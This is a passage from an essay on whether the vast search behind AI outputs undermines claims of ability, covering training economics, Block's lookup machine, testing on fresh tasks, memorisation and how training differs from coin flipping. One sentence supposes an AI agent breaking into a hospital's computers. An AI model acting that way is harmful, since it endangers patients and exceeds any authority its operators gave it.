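More recent definitions based on results have kept to performance and breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle disputes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), cites Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework as an example. The framework grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by how well they perform compared with people, and separately by how general they are. A third scale covers how independently a system operates, and none of the three scales measures cost.

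### Spreading the training cost

The economic argument accepts that cost matters but denies that the total is the right figure. Suppose that a model costs F to develop, that people use it N times, and that each use adds a marginal cost of m. The amortised cost, which includes each use's share of the development, is

F/N + m

If F is $1 billion and the model produces a trillion (10^12) answers, each answer's share of F is a tenth of a cent. The table assumes that m is one cent.

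| Answers produced (N) | Share of training cost (F/N) | Amortised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,000.01 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $1.01 |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cent | 1.1 cents |

Training makes up most of the cost of each answer until the model has produced 100 billion answers, when F/N equals m. After a trillion answers, another billion dollars wasted on failed experiments would have added only a tenth of a cent to the cost of each.

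One cent is a reasonable guess for a short answer. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of about 40 cents for reading a million tokens with a very large model, or 0.04 cents for a thousand-token question. Writing the answer costs more per token, and long reasoning or repeated attempts can push m far higher.

The coin has the opposite cost structure. F is only the price of the coin, and m is the cost of the entire search. The search for *Macbeth* would have to start from nothing even after the coin had produced *Hamlet*, so producing more plays would not lower the average cost. A model's training, by contrast, contributes to every answer the model gives afterwards.

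The formula proves less than this contrast suggests. A publisher also pays once to set a book in type and then prints copies cheaply, but a printing press cannot write. If the coin ever did produce *Hamlet*, somebody could spread the cost of the flips over a billion copies sold. The model differs from the press because its trillion answers respond to different questions, many of them new. This ability would be equally important if each answer cost a thousand dollars.

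Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, accepts the economic argument even though he thinks models learn badly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he complains that models need vastly more data than people do, and doubts that they have become much better at learning from less. But he does not expect this to stop companies from making money. He imagines a person with a strange learning disability who had to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who could work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as badly can serve billions of sessions, so a company can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training it and still profit.

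Patel's argument works best for common tasks. He describes companies hiring large numbers of experts to write examples for each skill, including polishing Word documents. If the examples for one skill cost $10 million and customers use it a billion times, that adds one cent to each use. If customers use it only a thousand times, it adds $10,000. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data, and there may be too few uses to spread the cost of examples for those problems.

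### Whether the sums work out in practice

N also depends on how long people keep using a model, which competition can shorten. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. Revenue from all its products was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to run them cost about $4 billion. Salaries and marketing used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. On these figures, GPT-5 did not pay for itself before its successor arrived.

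Sevilla and colleagues admit that research can't be cleanly divided between models, and some of the $5 billion will also have helped later ones. They mention that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. If each of them got 50 answers a week, which is only an assumption, the total over those eighteen weeks was about 800 billion. On that assumption, research and development added roughly 0.6 cents to each answer and computing 0.5 cents, against revenue of about 0.7 cents. OpenAI could therefore lose billions of dollars even though each answer cost only about a penny.

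Newer accounts look better for the companies. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined the prospectus that the AI company Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was about 0.69 times its computing costs in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 times in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing costs were $5.6 billion. Tully does not divide those costs between training and use, so we cannot tell from the ratio whether any particular model has repaid its development. Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and equipment. It cannot cancel about 70% of these commitments and must pay for them regardless of demand.

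### The argument from consequences

A translator who loses a contract to a language model loses it whether the model cost a million dollars to train or a billion. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same harm whatever it cost to train. In both cases, the effect depends on what the model can do now.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, takes this approach to policy. It advises governments to watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, and to ignore whether a system counts as AGI. The paper notes that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes.

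The price of each use affects the consequences. If an attack needs a million dollars of computing, criminals will save it for valuable targets, but if it needs ten dollars, they can try it on every dental practice in the country. Training cost has a less direct effect, because few organisations can reproduce an expensive model. But once the model exists, the training money has already been spent. Its owner does better to run it than to switch it off as long as customers pay more than m, even if they will never repay F. The Channel Tunnel was a terrible investment for its original shareholders, but trains still run through it. Similarly, the bankruptcy of AI companies might not protect translators from competition, because somebody else could buy the models and keep them running.

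Those who think the cost of production matters can fairly reply that all this shows only that a model's outputs can be useful or dangerous. That is compatible with the coin argument's conclusion, which is that a matching output does not show matching ability. A burglar who opens a safe with a lucky first guess takes as much money as an expert safe-cracker would, but the guess doesn't show that he knows how to crack safes. Profits don't settle the question either. Patel can say without contradiction that AI companies will make a fortune and that their models are poor learners, because one definition of intelligence he considers is how little data a learner needs.

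The reply works for a single break-in, but it is less convincing when the argument from consequences is about the future, as it usually is. A bank has no reason to fear a burglar who guessed one combination by luck more than anyone else, because his next guess will almost certainly fail. It should fear a burglar who keeps opening safes of different makes, even before it learns how many years of practice this took. Anyone who predicts that a model will keep winning translators' contracts, or breaking into hospitals it has never encountered, assumes that its success is more stable than luck.

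## The view that cost matters only as a sign of luck

Some people think the coin story shows only that the coin, like the lucky burglar and unlike the expert safe-cracker, lacks competence. On their view, the coin deserves no credit for *Hamlet* because nothing about it explains why *Hamlet* came up. It would deserve no more if the play had appeared on the first attempt, with almost no searching. They think the astronomical number of failures matters only as evidence that the success was luck.

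Such evidence is good but not conclusive. Suppose a learner fails her driving test nine times and passes on the tenth. She may have met quiet roads and a lenient examiner, or she may have learned to drive in the meantime. Her record fits either explanation, but a few more tests would show which is right. If she has learned, the nine failures reflect how she used to drive. Similarly, failures during a model's training count against the finished model only if training left it no better than before.

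This view explains why cost seems relevant without having to convert data, time and electricity into a common unit. It does require an account of how competence differs from luck, which philosophers have worked on extensively.

### The archer and the safe

The philosopher Ernest Sosa uses archery to distinguish achievements from lucky successes. He calls a shot accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. A review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back. The shot is both accurate and adroit, but it hits the target by luck. Sosa reserves the word "apt" for a shot that is accurate because it is adroit. More generally, he explains in 3:16 AM's *the virtue epistemologist* that an attempt is apt if and only if its success manifests the relevant competence of whoever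 made it.

The coin's *Hamlet* is accurate but not adroit, so it cannot be apt. A program that is good at algebra may answer an exam question correctly only because the worked solution was in its training data. As in the case of the two gusts, its skill does not explain its success. A system that is competent in general therefore does not necessarily deserve credit for every success, but one fluke does not show that it lacks competence.

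Sosa requires an achievement to come about "sufficiently through competence", which allows for degrees. This helps when people and machines share the work. If a program writes a hundred poems and an editor finds the only one worth printing, part of the competence behind that poem is the editor's, but if the program picks the poem itself, picking is part of the program's skill.

The guessed combination also raises a problem about the word "can". Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, gives the example of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. It is 448-961-5237, and she is able to dial those ten digits. Most of us would still say that she can't open the safe. She can open it only in the sense that some course of events compatible with the relevant facts ends with the door open, and a coin can write *Hamlet* only in that sense.

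The verdict also depends on how long she has. Ten digits allow ten billion combinations, so at ten seconds each she would need about 3,200 years to try them all. The same method would take her less than 28 hours on a four-digit padlock, and it would work on every such padlock. It seems right to say that Maisy can open any four-digit padlock in a little over a day, although she is no locksmith. Even blind search can therefore give someone an ability if they have enough time to finish it. Neither Maisy nor a locksmith who needs one minute succeeds by luck, but the locksmith's ability is much more useful, so the time she needs belongs in the description of what Maisy can do.

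### A machine that never fails

Ned Block's lookup machine is a harder case than the coin because it has no failures that would expose it. Block describes the machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and he imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, listing every one in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. Each time the judge replies, the machine picks again from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far and types the next line.

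The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge types. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. The man's moves are brilliant, and he is certain to score one point from the two games, but we can't judge his ability at chess from them.

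Block argues that this reasoning still allows machines to be intelligent, even though people design them all. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, would have an intelligence of its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents had a lot to do with it. The lookup machine is different because a programmer thought of each of its jokes in advance and entered it.

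The lookup machine is a problem for anyone who defines competence simply as a stable disposition to succeed. It has that disposition, at least for conversations of up to an hour. Asking it new questions would not expose it, because its table already covers them. On Sosa's account we could say that its success manifests the programmers' competence, but Block points out that the recorded conversations could logically have come into existence without any programmers. A coin could have produced the entire table by extraordinary luck, and the machine would then hold sensible conversations without any further luck. So a defender of this view must either accept, with Legg and Hutter, that the lookup machine is as good as any other, or add some condition about how a success comes about.

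### How fast the table grows

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine, and Block himself calculates how large it would have to be. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge types half of the sentences, this version still needs about 10^750 replies.

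Doubling the length of a conversation squares the number of entries the table must store. In computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed for a problem grow with its size, this is exponential growth. Under polynomial growth, by contrast, doubling the size of the problem multiplies the time or memory needed by some fixed number, such as four or eight. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a reply to Block's kind of example that relies on this contrast. A giant table may well understand nothing, but it is a philosophical fiction. If a compact and efficient program could hold the same conversations, we would need to explain how it did so with so little time and memory, and the explanation would probably include abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason.

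Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but does not endorse it. It would mean that two programs could behave identically and yet only one have a mind, because of how their sizes grow with the length of the conversation. He concludes only that, since a finite table could pass Turing's test in principle, anyone who claims that no computer could ever pass has to argue about the resources it would need. Aaronson also passes on a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. Finding it would then be as hopeless as getting Shakespeare from coin flips, but the program itself would be nothing like a lookup table.

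In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how long a conversation any table could cover. He assumes that each word of English carries about five bits of information. This is equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely ones, so every additional word multiplies the table's size by 32. At a natural speed of 200 words a minute, the table grows as follows.

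| Length of conversation | Words | Possible word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 | 10^25 |
| 30 seconds | 100 | 10^150 |
| 1 minute | 200 | 10^301 |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 10^1,505 |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | 10^18,062 |

For storage, Shieber generously assumes that the universe can hold one bit in every region 10^-35 metres across, the scale below which storing information would create a black hole. That is about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. A table that filled the universe would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the table would last about 800 words, still less than five minutes.

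Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortens the estimate by including the time it takes to search the table. No signal travels faster than light, so a larger memory takes longer to search. If the memory's radius exceeded about 13 light-seconds, or 4 million kilometres, a reply from its edge would arrive after the longest conversation stored in the table had ended. This limits the machine to about 27 seconds of conversation, however big or old the universe is. At a storage density closer to what engineers can achieve, a machine with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds.

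Block has two answers to arguments of this kind. First, his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone claims that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, a conceivable counterexample refutes the claim, even if the machine could not fit in the universe. Second, he thinks that people who amend the definition to exclude machines that need exponentially large resources have conceded his main point, because they now judge intelligence partly by what goes on inside the machine.

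Shieber accepts that the machine is conceivable and that some condition on the inner workings is needed. But he thinks a conversation can reveal whether a machine meets the condition, because no real machine could have stored replies to everything a judge might say over several minutes. So Block can be right about the concept of intelligence, and behaviour is still good evidence of intelligence in any machine we are likely to meet. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* traces a similar reply to remarks Turing made in a 1952 broadcast.

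The limit on size excludes only memorisation. Block also imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It could run for a year on the same equipment as for an hour, because it solves the same equations over and over again, so a test of its size relative to the conversation might not exclude it. Block thinks that it would still not be intelligent, although here many people's intuitions are much weaker than they are about the table. (Shieber reports that Block later thought a similar claim, about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, went too far.)

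### Asking for another

A machine can mislead a judge without storing everything. Block himself suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If you told the program that your father was afraid of everybody, it picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind when you thought of your father. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test (2014)* argues that the table has to be exhaustive and that the lookup example should not rest on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This rule is fair for the philosophical argument, but in practice a tester has to worry about a partial table with some tricks.

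The remedy is to test the system on new tasks of the same kind and count its failures. The tester chooses the kind of task and a budget for each attempt, then sets the tasks after the developers have finished the system. Any task the system doesn't complete within the budget counts as a failure, even if the system later produces something brilliant. The coin would fail at the first request for a sonnet, and so would the printer with *Hamlet* in its memory.

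Shieber shows how quickly such a test becomes convincing. Suppose we say that a system has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. A tester chooses k of them at random, and the system does well on more than three quarters. The probability that a system below the 50% mark would do this is less than

e^(−k/16)

With 100 random trials, this is about 1 in 500. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 10^27. The random choice matters as much as the number of trials. If its developers knew the questions in advance, a machine needs only enough memory to store the answers. But to answer most of the questions a tester might have chosen, it needs either an impossibly large table or some method of working out the replies.

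The same test works for systems that make many attempts at each task. Suppose a program solves a typical problem on one try in ten, the tries are independent, and an automatic check recognises a correct solution. With 50 tries per problem, it will succeed 99.5% of the time. This is a real ability of the program and the check together, and an honest description would mention the 50 tries. A program that succeeds on one try in a million would solve about one problem in 20,000 with the same number of tries. Either program could produce an impressive example, but testing them on a dozen new problems would almost certainly tell them apart.

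Shieber warns that this kind of evidence convinces only the person who chose the questions. If the judge keeps to subjects the program handles well, the transcript looks just as impressive to an outsider. He calls this a "cooked demo" and says it has made many language-processing researchers sceptical of published transcripts. The public usually sees AI systems through examples that somebody else picked.

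How hard the tester tries also matters. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, argue that a claim of ability means little unless it specifies who or what did the testing. They give the example of a coin toss, which is random enough to settle an argument if the person calling it can only watch the coin, but not if that person has sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. Similarly, a model can seem competent to a casual user but fail on questions designed by an expert. A fixed list of questions is a weak test because a model can learn shortcuts that happen to give the right answers.

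Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who spend more on a model should also spend more on testing it. This gives search cost another role. A vast search does not reduce the value of a model's answers, but it gives the model more chances to pick up the test material or a shortcut, so testers have to work harder to find questions that are effectively new to it.

Universities have long used an oral version of this test. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) recalls that Turing compared his game to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Examiners follow up on the student's answers, so students can't easily prepare for all their questions. Rapaport distinguishes this aggressive probing from the friendly conversations that most people have with language models. He is less interested in a single pass than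 in whether a system consistently passes many tests with many judges.

### Understanding and authorship

A system that kept passing would have shown that its success was not luck. This answers the coin argument but leaves open whether the system understands what it writes. Block's particle calculator could pass as many vivas as you could, since it would give your answers. Rapaport responds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. That may be sensible advice about how society will treat these systems, but it does not settle whether they understand.

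Fresh outputs do not settle who deserves credit for a work either. In the arts, some people think credit depends on how the work came about. Keith Holyoak, a cognitive scientist and poet, makes this case in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025) with his own poem "The Sifter". His house burned down in the Los Angeles fires of 2025. A few months later, he saw a television drama in which a dying prince talks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. It reminded him of the people in protective suits he had watched picking through the ruins of his neighbourhood. He wrote the poem over three and a half months and was stuck for most of that time. He eventually worked in a patch of sea grass he saw in Sweden and the memory of his newborn son's gaze.

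The day after he finished, Holyoak gave the prince's words to GPT-5, then OpenAI's current model, and asked for an 18-line poem. It began writing within about 15 seconds. He showed both poems, without saying which was which, to a very senior poet and critic and to a much younger poet who had won an award as a Youth Poet Laureate. Both poets correctly identified the machine's poem. The younger poet found it "unoriginal and bland", and the senior one called it a closed system of platitudes.

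The study compared only two poems, one by Holyoak and one by GPT-5. Two judges guessing independently would both be right a quarter of the time, although these two did give reasons. Holyoak chose the human poem, the model and the prompt. He used the model's first attempt, whereas his own poem had gone through months of revision, so if anything the person had more time and more attempts. Holyoak acknowledges that the study was small and that plenty of human poets write as badly as GPT-5 did. He also cites research in which non-expert readers preferred AI poems to human ones and often thought people had written them.

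Holyoak's main argument does not depend on who won. He compares a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot in the right way is a shoe, but a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. He thinks art is partly like a footprint, because a poem is supposed to express its author's feelings, and in his view a language model has none. If he is right, passing the fresh-output test can't make a model a poet in this sense, even if it produces ten thousand fine poems in a row. Unlike the coin's discarded attempts, the months Holyoak spent on "The Sifter" do not count against him, because they are how his own life got into the poem.

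A critic could reply that readers can enjoy an anonymous poem without knowing anything about its origin. Holyoak accepts something like this for everyday songs and film scripts, which he expects to sell whether or not they are authentic. He also accepts that in many other fields the product matters more than the process, and that we would welcome a cure for cancer whether a person or a machine found it.

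## Whether training a model resembles flipping a coin

The coin argument's third premise is that a vast search lies behind AI outputs that match people's. The comparison with a coin also requires that this search resembled flipping, and the three views first differ on whether it did. A critic who thinks training amounts to luck and repetition will discount whatever the model produces, while someone who thinks training builds a skill will not.

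### Keeping what is right

The line from *The Merry Wives of Windsor* takes about 2^400 tries if the flipper starts over after every failure. If a helper with a copy of the line checks each flip, and the flipper moves on to the next bit as soon as the current one is right, each bit takes two flips on average. The whole line then takes about 800 flips, which is perhaps an hour's work. The number of flips needed therefore depends on the procedure, and nobody can work it out from the finished text.

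*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) makes this comparison for words of any length, in reply to people who say that life has not had time to evolve. Its guesser tries all the letters at once, keeps the correct ones and guesses the others again. For a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, guessing every letter again each round takes about K^L rounds, but keeping the correct letters takes about K log L. With 20,000 letters and an alphabet of 40, that is roughly 400 rounds instead of 10^32,041.

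The best-known demonstration is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Its target was Hamlet's line "Methinks it is like a weasel". A monkey typing at random on 27 keys would need about 10^40 tries to produce those 28 characters. Dawkins's program started with 28 random characters, made copies with occasional errors, and repeated the process with whichever copy most resembled the target. In one run it reached the target in 43 generations. Even with a thousand copies in each generation, that would be only 43,000 phrases. Dawkins called the process cumulative selection because each generation starts from the result of the last one.

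But the program contained the phrase from the start, and the flipper's helper had a copy of the line. If one side of the coin is wrong, the other must be right, so 400 answers would have been enough to spell out the line. The helper therefore in effect dictated it. Dawkins acknowledged that evolution is different, since it has no distant target and favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce now.

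The weasel program does refute one inference, that anything in a large space must be hard to find. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this inference to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and others, who argued that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. By their count, a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges replies that situations resemble one another, so a system that can handle one has made progress on many others.

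The reply holds only where near misses are recognisably better than wild ones. They aren't when guessing a 400-bit encryption key, because a key with 399 correct bits fails as completely as one with 200, so the guesser can't tell which is closer. We therefore need to know what feedback training provides, and whether the result is anything more than a copy of the target.

### Educated monkeys

Better guesses also shorten the search. In *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, Kontoyiannis (2025) imagines a monkey that types at random but produces only statistically typical English. This monkey would type "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late" in about 73,000 years.

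The calculation uses the entropy rate of English, h, which is the average amount of information in each new character, given everything before it. If the next letter is easy to predict, it carries little information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that there are about 2^(hℓ) typical texts of ℓ characters, all roughly equally likely. A particular one therefore turns up after about 2^(hℓ) keystrokes. (Every keystroke completes a new stretch of 50 characters, so we do not have to multiply by 50.) With Kontoyiannis's estimate of 0.863 bits per character, the sum goes as follows:

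1. The line contains 50 × 0.863 = 43.15 bits of information.
2. The monkey needs about 2^43.15, or 9.8 × 10^12, keystrokes.
3. It types 52 words a minute, at five characters a word including the space. That is 4.33 characters a second, or about 137 million a year.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives about 71,000 years.

The published figure is slightly higher because Kontoyiannis rounds an exponent. The monkey types at the speed of an average person, but 24 hours a day. If it worked eight hours a day, it would need about 214,000 years.

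The estimate of h matters far more, because h is in the exponent. Shannon's 1951 estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The monkey would need about eight years at the lower figure and about 270 billion years at the higher one. Kontoyiannis also mentions a well-regarded statistical estimate of 1.13 bits, which gives about 750 million years. The figure of 73,000 years is therefore very rough, but all these times are tiny compared with the 2.7 × 10^63 years that an uneducated monkey with 27 keys would need.

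Typing the line at random is as unlikely as flipping 400 heads in a row, but a knowledge of English reduces that to about 43. A million educated monkeys could expect to type the line in less than a month, so Emily Bender's remark about a million monkeys typing for a million years would be high praise if the monkeys were educated. Education is not enough for long works, since Kontoyiannis calculates that one educated monkey would need 10^42,277 years to type *Hamlet*.

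Researchers estimated the figure of 0.863 by compressing text with Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. The educated monkey is therefore more or less a language model that got its education from pretraining and writes whatever comes next, without a prompt.

### From a probability to a number of samples

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate its chance of writing a particular passage by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. Suppose that after "Better" a model gives "three" a probability of 0.5, then "hours" 0.8 and then "too" 0.9. The chance that it writes all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. As with the coin, dividing 1 by this probability gives the expected number of samples needed, about 2.8.

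Small differences in the average probability compound quickly over a longer passage. The table shows the expected number of samples for one particular 50-token passage.

| Average probability per token | Expected samples |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 194 |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 9% | 2 × 10^52 |
| 1 in 32,000 (a blind choice from a vocabulary of that size) | 1.8 × 10^225 |

Typical English is near the 9% row, if we take Kontoyiannis's entropy rate and assume about four characters per token.

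Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this calculation to find out which books models had memorised. They gave each model a passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue word for word. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, one of Meta's Llama models had a 35.2% chance of producing the exact words, or about once in every 2.84 attempts.

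As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the models' training data ended. In one 2025 novel, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion (10^16) chance of being generated, which they call in effect a "monkey at the typewriter" event. They count a passage as memorised only if its probability is at least one in a thousand, which is about 10 trillion times higher.

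Most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that at each step the book's next token was overwhelmingly more probable than any alternative. A model that does this is like the printer with *Hamlet* in its memory, so the quality of the prose is not evidence that the model can write.

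The huge numbers in the table don't have that implication for new text, because any good paragraph will do. A human novelist would also almost never write a paragraph we had specified in advance. The probability of producing an exact passage is therefore a poor test of skill, though it is a test for memorisation. A better test of skill is how many of the model's paragraphs are good, and a current model can usually write a readable one at the first attempt.

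### What a training step does

In pretraining, the feedback comes from text that people have written. Suppose the text reads "Better three hours too soon", and that after "too" the model gives "late" a probability of 50%, "early" 30% and "soon" 20%. (A real model spreads its probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens.) The training program measures the error as the loss, which is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss would be zero if the model had given "soon" a probability of 100%.

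The program then calculates the slope of the loss for every weight. The slope shows whether a small increase in that weight would make the loss larger or smaller, and how steeply. Finally, the program changes each weight by a small amount in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η sets the size of the step. This method is gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contrasts it with "Guess & Check", which draws all the weights at random and tests whether the loss is low enough. Guess and check is the coin's method, applied to weights instead of letters.

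A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If we treat the three scores as the weights, the slopes are −0.8 for "soon", +0.5 for "late" and +0.3 for "early". One step with η set to 1 raises the probability of "soon" from 20% to 46%, and lowers "late" to 31% and "early" to 23%. Someone guessing new scores would not know which ones to raise.

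In a real model, the scores depend on billions of weights, and the program computes a slope for each. To find those slopes by trial, it would have to nudge one weight, run the model, put the weight back and repeat billions of times. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes all the slopes at once with roughly as much computation as three runs of the model.

Flipping a coin doesn't change its odds, but each training step changes the model slightly. Because the model uses the same weights for every text, a change that makes "soon" more likely in one text will also affect what it predicts after "arrived a day too", for better or worse. Over trillions of tokens, changes that help with many texts tend to accumulate, while those that help with only one tend to be overwritten unless that text is repeated often.

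Pretraining and Dawkins's weasel program both use a checker that contains the right answer. But the weasel program could produce only the phrase it had been given, while a trained model can be tested on text that no checker showed it. In the 2025 novel, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had an average probability of about 48% per token. The figure for typical English is 9%, which is still nearly 3,000 times the chance of picking the right token blindly from 32,000.

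### Blind guessing that works

Someone who compares training to flipping a coin can cite an experiment in which random guessing succeeded. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) created up to 5,000 versions of each pretrained model by making small random changes to all its weights. They scored each version on a small set of problems and had the best 50 vote on answers to new questions. They used no gradients, and no guess drew on the results of an earlier one. In most of their tests, which covered mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, this method matched or beat standard post-training methods that used the same amount of training computation.

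The comparison slightly favored random guessing, which used 50 answers per question while some rival methods used only one. Part of the gain was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0% of answers became correct only because the altered models put them in the required format. But a further 12.3% became correct on problems the original model had got wrong.

The same procedure achieved almost nothing with untrained networks, whatever their size. Gan and Isola's explanation is that good solutions are rare near the weights of a small or untrained model but common near those of a large pretrained one. They reproduced this difference with a tiny network that predicts how a curve continues. Without pretraining, a thousand random changes to its weights had hardly any effect on its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some of the changes made it very good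 at continuing a straight line.

Blind search can work well when good candidates are common, and pretraining makes them common. The search adds very little information. Specifying which 50 of 5,000 altered models to keep takes about 400 bits, the same as one line of Shakespeare stored as computer text, while the models contain billions of numbers. Nearly all the ability must therefore have been present before the search began.

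### Sampling and keeping the successes

Reinforcement learning is the standard stage of training that looks most like flipping a coin. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem and a program marks them right or wrong before each update. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, these updates look like ordinary training on examples, except that the model wrote the examples. The developer generates text at random, discards the failures and trains the model on the rest.

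The feedback also carries little information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates that k attempts at a problem supply at most k bits of useful information, one for each mark. *SRPO* (2026) notes that the length of the attempt makes no difference. A model that writes a page of reasoning is trained only on whether the final answer was right. A 4,000-character page by somebody else would give it about 3,450 bits to train on, at Kontoyiannis's entropy rate. Many of those bits would be irrelevant to the problem, whereas all the information in a mark is relevant. That helps to explain how so little feedback can be useful to a model that has already learned a lot.

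Reinforcement learning depends on a model that already succeeds now and then, so it would not be useful for a coin. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including a success. If it succeeds on one try in a million, the chance is 0.0016%, and when every attempt in a group fails, there is no success to reinforce. A coin trained this way to write Shakespeare would almost certainly not earn its first reward before the stars burned out.

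Researchers disagree about how much training adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that the original models often catch up with their trained versions when given enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that practice on simple steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning that it couldn't build before.

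Part of this disagreement may be about how many attempts to allow. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 21% of the time. Before training, the model could write the proof only in the sense that a coin could write *Hamlet*, which is that the chance was not zero. So a critic who uses the coin to deny ability can hardly say that training only sharpened an ability the model already had.

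The deflationary reading partly supports the critic. If training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, much of the credit belongs to pretraining, and so to the people who wrote the pretraining text. But the trained model's successes are still not luck, because its higher success rate carries over to new questions.

### Who picks out the play

Coin flips could produce Shakespeare's text, but someone would have to pick it out from the rest of the output. The blog post *LLMs produce plausible noise* (2026) similarly describes language models as a better kind of random number generator, and argues that only external, deterministic systems can make their output meet a required standard. Calling the noise plausible is a large concession, since making it plausible accounts for the whole difference between 400 bits and 43. But the post is right that someone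 or something has to check the output, and the coin story leaves out how much work that can take.

In *The Library of Babel*, Borges returned to his library of every possible book and gave it exact dimensions: 410 pages to a book, 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line. The alphabet has 25 symbols, so there are about 10^1,834,097 books. All the great works are on the shelves, but finding one takes as much information as writing it. An address that singles out one book must contain about 6.1 million bits, and writing the book means choosing one of 25 symbols 1,312,000 times, which also comes to about 6.1 million bits.

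A catalogue would not help, because the library has thousands of false ones as well as a true one, and the reader would first have to know which to trust. One of Borges's characters proposes finding book A by looking up its position in book B, finding book B by looking up its position in book C, and so on to infinity.

An online version of the library has the same problem, even though a room's address needs only 3,260 characters and each book has 1,312,000. A web page about it, also called *The Library of Babel*, explains that the site contains every possible page of 3,200 characters, but not every possible combination of pages. The address is about as long as the page it finds.

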